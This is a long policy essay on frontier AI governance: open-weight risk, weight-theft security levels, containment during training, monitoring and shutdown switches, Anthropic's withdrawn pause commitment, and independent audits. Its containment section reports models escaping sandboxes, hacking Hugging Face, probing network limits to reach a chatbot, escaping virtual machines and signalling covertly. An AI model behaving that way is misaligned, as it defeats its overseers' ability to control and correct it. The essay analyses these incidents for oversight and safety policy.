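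Supporters of openness value the same lack of control. Researchers with the weights can examine how a model works inside and repeat an experiment years later on the same version, whereas a hosted model may change or be withdrawn. Companies can adapt an open-weight model to their own data and keep that data on their own machines. Airbnb told congressional investigators that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility" (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

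Openness also reduces dependence on a few firms. Fable's customers lost access to the model for almost three weeks in June because of a dispute they had no part in. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it. A host can also limit what its competitors do. Anthropic at first silently gave worse answers to people who asked Fable 5 for help with training frontier models. After protests, it switched them to Opus 4.8 instead and told them so. A developer may have a safety reason for such a limit, but the limit also hinders rivals.

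Competition has also brought down prices. According to Uren, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers pay the developer to run them. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens in American requests made through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. That doesn't include companies that run the models themselves, so actual use may be much higher.

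### The House chairs' report

These figures come from a report that the Republican chairs of two US House committees published on 20 November 2026, after investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In July, the chairs had acknowledged that Chinese models could offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

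The report's recommendations would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairs warn of growing dependence on China and of functions that ordinary security tests may miss. They also allege that some Chinese developers copied abilities from American models by training on their answers, a technique called distillation. If so, the case for relying on hosted filters is weaker, because a copy can have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

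Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the chairs still want a national programme to produce American open-weight models, with public computing power and shared testing facilities. They found that American companies turn to Chinese models partly because no domestic alternative matches them on price and performance. Anyone who downloaded the new American models could remove the refusals from those too. The programme could therefore reduce dependence on China without making misuse harder.

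Uren supports the programme but finds the report vague about specific security risks. Any AI system may have flaws that tests miss, so companies should plan for them wherever a model comes from. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and uses overlapping safeguards. These precautions protect a careful company from the model it uses, but a criminal who downloads the same model has no reason to add them.

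### Marginal risk

Much of the argument about open weights depends on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to some baseline. Anthropic used the same measure when it argued that weaker models could find everything Amazon's technique revealed.

Its severity scale uses the same test. One example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

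The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack would be 1 in 100,000 with no AI, is 4 in 100,000 with the models already available, and would be 5 in 100,000 after a new release. If a standard allows an added risk of 2 in 100,000, the new model passes when compared with today's models, since it adds 1 in 100,000, but fails when compared with a world without AI, where the increase is 4 in 100,000. Five such releases could each pass when compared with the models available at the time, and together raise the chance to 9 in 100,000. A committee could guard against this by also limiting the total increase since a fixed date.

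The baseline should also reflect what attackers can use. In an Anthropic test on known Firefox flaws, which left out some of the browser's usual defences, Mythos 5.1 without safeguards wrote a working exploit in 98% of attempts, against 52% for Opus 5. The public can't get that performance from Fable 5.1, because its filters pass such tasks to Opus 4.8. An open-weight model as capable as Mythos would add a lot of risk, even though a hosted model with the same abilities already exists. A developer that used the hosted model's raw test scores as its baseline would wrongly conclude that its release added no risk.

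If a competitor will publish an equally capable model in six months, keeping the first one closed prevents the extra risk only until then. The delay may still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software. It helps less against a danger that no one can reduce in six months, such as a new route to a biological weapon, though even then fewer people can attempt an attack during the delay.

Some analysts reject a purely relative test. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues for judging Chinese AI systems by what they can do and not just by how far they lag behind American ones. A model a year behind the leaders can still be good enough for a serious attack. The objection to an absolute test is that it could forbid a model whose help is already widely available elsewhere, which would deprive the public of its benefits without hindering attackers. A committee needs to estimate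 the absolute risk to know how serious the problem is, and the marginal risk to know whether stopping one release would reduce it.

### Where the sides divide

The Commerce Department and Anthropic mainly disagreed about how strong a safeguard must be and who should judge it. The disagreement over open weights is more basic, because it concerns which harms count and which controls a standard can require. Someone who counts only the harm a release adds will accept many open-weight models that someone worried about total capability would keep closed. The House chairs propose another way to choose which systems to cover, based on a model's country of origin. Their ban would cover a weak Chinese model but not a powerful American one.

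The choice of control can decide whether open-weight models are allowed, even if nobody debates that question. If a standard requires the developer to filter 99% of dangerous requests, no open-weight model can comply, because other people can run it without the developer's filters. Members who thought they were voting on the quality of filters would have voted to ban open weights. If the standard instead limits the added risk, a developer can comply by hosting the model behind strong filters or by publishing a model that adds little risk even after users have removed its refusals. Examiners would test the hosted model by attacking the whole system, including its filters, but before an open-weight model was released, they would have to remove its refusals and retrain it as a determined attacker might.

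## How should developers secure, contain and stop their models?

Developers need controls beyond the filters on a hosted model, because those filters don't help if a thief copies the model's weights or if the model gets onto the internet before its developer has released it. Hardly anyone objects to such controls in principle. Most of the disagreement is about which attackers to plan for, how much to slow research down, and whether one company should stop while its competitors continue.

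### Protecting weights from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the whole cost of training it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported $78 million for GPT-4, while running a model of that period cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff, and defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

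| Level | Attacker | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
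| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each security level (SL) lists controls that should stop a certain type of attacker. The lists rest on expert judgement. The more than 30 specialists RAND interviewed largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

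They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a developer could not secure its weights without cutting that number to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND's specialists also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Copying out a one-terabyte model at one megabyte per second would take almost 12 days, which gives a security team time to notice. But a popular service may need to send data to its customers faster than that, and a thief could try to hide the stolen data in ordinary traffic. Some specialists thought such limits extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

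Developers' own promises are hard to match to these levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping its "ASL-3" protections, whatever its competitors do. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is not RAND's SL3. Since May 2025, Anthropic has not required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. SL4 appears only in the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which apply to models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research.

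OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. That wording doesn't specify what kind of attacker the safeguards must stop, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI is promising more or less than other companies.

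The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't require a RAND level either. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer sets its own "Security Goal", which names the attackers it plans to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". This list comes closest to SL3, but each developer decides whether to expect a foreign intelligence service.

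An appendix lists specific controls, such as encryption and background checks, but a developer can replace most of them with others that achieve the same purpose. The code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a developer can compare its security against. It also exempts any model less capable than one already available for download.

Those who want stricter security point to what states can do. RAND notes that, by the US government's assessment, several foreign agencies can penetrate American critical infrastructure, so the security rules for power stations and pipelines would not be enough for model weights. States also reuse their tools, so each further attack costs little. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write the requirements. In 2024 RAND considered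 SL5 not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

The main argument against committing to SL4 or SL5 now is the loss of productivity and convenience. RAND accepts that this loss is much larger at SL4 than at lower levels, and its specialists disagreed most about the controls that would slow work down. Anthropic gives another reason for not requiring ASL-3 to protect against some insiders. The kind of weapons attack it has in mind would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and it thinks a universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to that than theft.

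Worry about state attackers can be a reason for or against adopting SL4. If a developer is a year ahead of a rival country and reaching SL4 delays its research by three months, it is certain to lose a quarter of its lead, whereas theft would erase all of it. For someone who counts only the lead, the delay is worthwhile only if theft would otherwise be more than 25% likely and SL4 would prevent it. Someone who also counts what the thief could do with a model without safeguards would accept the delay at a lower probability.

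Weights are also only part of a developer's lead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to the methods behind a model. An employee could reveal some of these methods in a short conversation, which limits on how fast data leaves a building would not prevent.

### Containing models during training and testing

Developers have to find out whether a model can hack before they know how it will use that ability. Most run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated software environment. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing without their usual safeguards escaped through a software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

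Other developers have had similar failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed an incident in which a model got beyond its test environment. In September all three companies signed the White House Accord, which includes a performance requirement that their models must not hack or access systems in unintended ways.

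OpenAI's second incident shows how hard that is to guarantee. On 20 September, a model in training was supposed to identify the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested its network access, found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case for the run that the model could not reach the live internet. The model bypassed the restrictions even though the training process already correctly penalised this behaviour.

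OpenAI has since restarted training, which it says runs without any live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists the barriers: a sandbox that restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The company also uses teams of its strongest models to attack these barriers.

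OpenAI kept a few connections after July for purposes such as logging and authentication, and its attacking models found flaws in almost all of them that gave the models limited internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that the models also escaped from virtual machines and found a hidden way to signal to one another. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws, but so many discoveries in a few months suggest that others remain. OpenAI concludes that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone.

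OpenAI's other main defence is monitoring. Automated systems watch what a model does and alert staff. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, though engineers who build a monitor after an incident already know what it has to catch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

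In a live case in September, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether it should stop. Someone halted it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Under a rule that OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

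The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, describes Control Room, the central system OpenAI now has for halting work. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces any output. Control Room denies permission if someone has halted the job. The machines store each permission for a short time, so a halt can take up to 35 seconds to take effect. If Control Room itself fails, all requests stop until it recovers.

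Those 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt. In September nearly all of the delay came before anyone gave an order, so a faster switch alone would have changed little. Control Room addresses this by letting a monitor order the halt without waiting for a person, though, as with filters, this leads to false alarms.

### Which containment rules could everyone follow?

The time limit on halting would be the easiest of OpenAI's changes to turn into a standard. An examiner could order an unannounced halt and time it without knowing how the system works. A committee would still have to decide whether timing starts at the order or at the first alert, and how long a halt may take. A model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce 3,500 in 35 seconds, and a thousand copies could together produce 3.5 million. A company that rents its computers might also depend on its cloud provider to meet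 the limit.

A ban on live internet access in training raises practical difficulties. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation do not need the live web, but it had to build a large offline substitute, which a smaller developer might not be able to afford. OpenAI's products also include agents that browse and shop for users, and those agents will eventually have to use live websites. Engadget reports that OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, but does not say what those safeguards would be.

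The September model was already supposed to have no live access, so a developer could have formally complied with such a rule and still had the incident. A better standard would require developers to have a model at least as capable as the contained one attack the containment. As with tests of filters, though, a weak attacker's failure would be little evidence that the containment is secure.

Some less conspicuous practices would suit a standard well. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning include storing unalterable records of what agents did. An examiner can check this easily, and it hardly restricts research. Prompt reporting is another such practice. The EU code, in the version titled *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives a developer five days to report its model's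 involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, including one where the model copies out its own weights. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The EU code also calls for sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. OpenAI had a sandbox in July, so a standard that only required one would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

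People also disagree about whether any of this should be compulsory. President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and a former British official, called the July incident a "quintessential warning shot" and asked for meaningful regulation, as Common Dreams reported.

### Switching off a model

People who say that a developer must be able to stop may mean switching off a running system, halting a training run, or pausing the development of stronger models. Switching off a system interrupts everyone who relies on it. Halting a training run does not affect existing products and may lose only a few hours of work if engineers have saved a recent copy. A pause in development can last for months and give competitors time to catch up.

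In 2024, California's legislature tried to require developers to be able to shut down their models. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed the means to promptly stop the training and every version of the model under its control, which the bill called a "full shutdown". The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

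The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected in Fortune in August 2024 that this "kill switch" would discourage programmers from building on open models, because they would fear that someone could delete the models. The final text limited the duty to models the developer controlled, which excluded copies that other people had downloaded. That answered much of Li's objection, but it also meant the clause would not work on a dangerous open-weight model once it had spread.

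Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by their cost and computing power and could miss smaller ones in riskier uses, so the veto did not settle the argument about shutdown.

Microsoft has since addressed shutdown by specifying how a model should behave. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal covered in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

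Control Room can stop a model that resists shutdown, because it withholds the permission the model needs to run. But it works only on machines connected to it. If a model copied itself to someone else's computer, its developer would have no switch to turn the copy off, and the model's training to accept shutdown might be the only protection left. Examiners can test a switch by using it, but testing whether a model accepts shutdown is harder because the model may recognise the test.

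### Pausing development

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment had appeared to require a pause if Anthropic could not make its models safe enough. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it had always been conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections.

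Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the prisoners' dilemma again, with pausing as the cooperative choice. Williams and Freund report a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a capability threshold, because reaching one could trigger very expensive protections or a pause.

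In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of nonbinding safety goals. It has also made two conditional promises about models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their safety.

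Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic fears most. Both also depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition has been met. Its policy says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the company at the time.

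Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. The blogger thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has basically replaced hard limits on releasing models with arguments that it itself finds reasonable. thezvi still thinks that withdrawing a commitment openly is better than breaking it quietly.

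Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly signal that the danger was real and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits high risk while defending a release will attract less attention. Other companies may also weaken their promises without adopting the new reports. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should campaign harder for regulation. On balance, they prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

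OpenAI's conduct later in the year is some evidence that a leading developer can stop by itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model, which might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

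OpenAI said the costs and delays of its tighter security were significant. But a pause of days or weeks does not test Anthropic's argument, which is about a pause long enough for a developer to lose its lead. OpenAI also had a specific problem to fix each time. A developer that paused because it could not tell whether its model was safe might not know when to resume.

OpenAI chose when to stop and what it had to repair before restarting. The EU code also leaves much of that choice to the developer. A company that signs the code writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it may continue developing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. That condition sounds like the promise that Anthropic withdrew.

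## Who should check the controls, and against what?

A developer that writes its own criteria for acceptable risk can also declare that it has met them. In an audit, someone outside the company examines its systems or controls against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what audits of the leading AI developers would involve.

### What an audit needs

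An auditor needs a clearly defined subject. A developer runs many systems, including internal models and versions for particular customers. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with the public chatbot may wrongly conclude that the whole company is safe. Even for the chatbot, the result can go out of date within days as the developer changes the system. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors and recommend examining the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

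The auditor also needs specific criteria. Anyone with the right records can check whether every account with access to the weights uses multifactor authentication, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether security is "appropriate".

An auditor needs both access to evidence and independence from the company, and can have one without the other. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model review a draft risk report. The model could read internal messages, documents and code. Its 24-minute review was largely favourable but included three criticisms, which Anthropic published. Few outside reviewers get that much access, but this was a Claude model assessing Claude models, as the review noted.

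Finally, the auditor should state how much confidence the work supports. "We found no problem in three weeks" is a much weaker claim than "there is no problem". Auditors in other industries already distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance.

### Following the rules or having good ones

Suppose Company A's policy requires it to ask a model ten questions about weapons before each release, while Company B's policy requires outside experts to spend a month attacking the model. A always follows its policy, but B once stops its tests a week early. An auditor who checks each company against its own policy will pass A and fail B, even though B tests its models much harder. If customers reward a pass, B has a reason to weaken its policy so that it passes next year.

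Checking a company against its own rules is still useful, because some companies publish strict rules and ignore them. An auditor with OpenAI's logs could report that the company broke its own 30-minute rule in September by halting a training run too slowly. The auditor wouldn't need to decide whether 30 minutes is the right limit.

An auditor needs a criterion from outside the company to judge whether the company's rules are adequate. OpenAI's proposal for a US federal law includes a yearly independent audit. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the audit would test whether a developer follows its own framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. The proposal also relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist.

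Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws generally require a developer to have some safety policy but set few requirements for its content. An auditor who starts from the law may therefore end up checking the company against its own policy.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify companies' claims and to evaluate their practices against outside standards. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit:

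| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on and off; some internal documents and written statements | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice |
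| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; safety cases; decision records; staff from several departments | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models and their weights, training data, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties |
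| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records and the hardware itself, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated |

An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The audit takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the tested model is the one customers get. That audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. All these estimates are very uncertain.

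Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier developers because evaluators can already do it. They concede that some other professions would not call it an audit. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, because it can expose negligence and cherry-picked results that an AAL-1 auditor would probably accept on trust. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of that year if companies and evaluators invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with large investments.

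Sampling limits what an AAL-2 audit can establish. If a company skipped its safety review for 10 of 1,000 internal releases, an auditor who checked 20 releases at random would have an 82% chance of missing all ten. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to check about 260. If the company had skipped 100 reviews, a sample of 20 would miss them all only 12% of the time. An AAL-2 auditor is more likely to detect frequent lapses than rare ones, and may detect neither if the company hides the records.

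The levels measure how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company follows weak rules. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for frontier AI audits. They also see no reliable way yet to tell whether a company has shown an auditor everything that matters, since an employee could carry a model's weights out on a USB stick. The field is also short of people, with probably only a few hundred working full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI.

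### A board to keep the criteria current

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing fixed audit standards now would do harm, because different groups would publish inconsistent documents that would all soon be out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to read and create images. In early 2023, outside programmers released AutoGPT, which used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. No auditor of the underlying model had foreseen or tested for that use.

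Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board that would keep developing and revising audit methods, as boards in accounting do. Auditors would examine how a company builds a model as well as the finished product, because someone can corrupt the training data in ways that are undetectable in the final model. Before training, a developer might also have to record what it expects the model to be able to do, so that an auditor could later check for surprises. Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to assess safety culture, and people harmed by AI systems to help decide what auditors examine.

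Brundage and colleagues also want a permanent body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States set up that board after the collapse of the energy company Enron exposed failures in financial auditing. The AI version would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and revoke the credentials of bad ones. Under both proposals, an audit's goals should stay stable while its methods change.

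A board could replace an outdated test much faster than a committee that revises its standard every five years. But the board's members would still have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Khan points out that when a body keeps updating its own standards, the most technically capable companies can keep influencing it. Public consultation on each change would reduce that danger but make updates somewhat slower.

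### What auditors may see

An auditor needs a version of the model without safeguards to estimate the worst it could do. Finding out which models staff use before release requires records that customers never see. Developers worry that sharing all this will expose trade secrets or give attackers another way in.

Recent incidents support the security concern. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had exceeded the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. The same month METR, the non-profit testing organisation, reported that attackers had stolen one of its keys and later probed its systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

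RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, which summarises a Reuters report, says developers are considering having company staff supervise auditors at work and barring auditors from working for competing developers at the same time. Few people are qualified to do this work, and the ban would leave each developer with fewer auditors to choose from. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The ban would also remove a benefit that Brundage and colleagues see in shared auditors, who can compare companies and pass on good practices.

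In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, including company laptops and office space. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the researchers cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Six people can investigate a particular incident well, but they would struggle to vouch for the entire company.

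Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said publicly that they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators unless the company makes clear what they can share.

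### What auditors may publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators with less access have different terms. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier do not.

OpenAI kept more control over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. RBC-Ukraine reported that OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions remained.

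Even justified redactions limit what outsiders can check. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redaction made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A regulator or a second auditor could read the full version in confidence, but everyone else would have to trust them.

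### Who should pay for the audit?

An auditor who depends on a client's money has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit would have put both fees at risk. Andersen also audited work it had helped design.

Anthropic faces a similar objection over Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. The two companies already have a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude under their partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

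There is a reasonable case for making the audited company pay for the audit, since it creates the risk and can afford the bill. Companies have long paid Underwriters Laboratories to test their products. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want research into payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. They do not recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence about which works best.

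Changing who pays evaluators would not remove every conflict of interest. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but even a well-funded evaluator needs a developer's permission to study that developer's next unreleased model. A legal right of access would protect an evaluator's independence in a way that donations cannot.

### Private or government auditors?

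Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to match industry salaries and keep up with the technology, and that private auditors prevent one institution from holding too much power over AI. Khan replies that the United States has only about five frontier developers, so a government team might be faster to build than a private profession, and more independent. Governments also have classified intelligence and weapons expertise that private firms lack.

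Checks by a public authority are not necessarily rigorous. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In a survey of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from management. A government that leaves the technical checks to AI developers could repeat that mistake.

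Some people who call for stricter rules on auditors would also profit from them. Six developers have agreed under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai objects that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, and recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses.

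*Frontier AI Auditing* has similar connections. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which maintains the AIUC-1 standard. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the company also helps fund AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote such audits. These interests do not make the arguments wrong, but the people who sell accredited audits should not be the only ones to design the accreditation scheme, because a demanding scheme could shut out small specialists as well as incompetent firms.

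### Audits carried out by late 2026

METR has published the longest series of outside reviews described here. They include:

| Date | Developer | What METR examined |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | A pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage work |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Methods for assessing the risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | The sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 |
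| March 2026 | Anthropic | Some of the systems that monitor its internal agents |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | The section on automated AI research in its February risk report |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, before release |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, before release |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | The section on misalignment in its August risk report |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | The system that monitors its internal agents for misalignment |
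| November 2026 | Anthropic | The section on automated AI research in its August risk report |

METR's pilot review (2025), which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits, used unredacted internal material, written answers from Anthropic and interviews with key employees. METR could therefore judge the evidence behind the company's argument as well as the published text.

These reviews were narrow. Several covered only one section of a report, so a favourable result on automated research does not apply to biological weapons or the theft of model weights. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied heavily on unpublished tests and an internal survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out.

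Other organisations have done less visible work. US and British government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Google DeepMind has used outside assessors but often does not name them. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before release and no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

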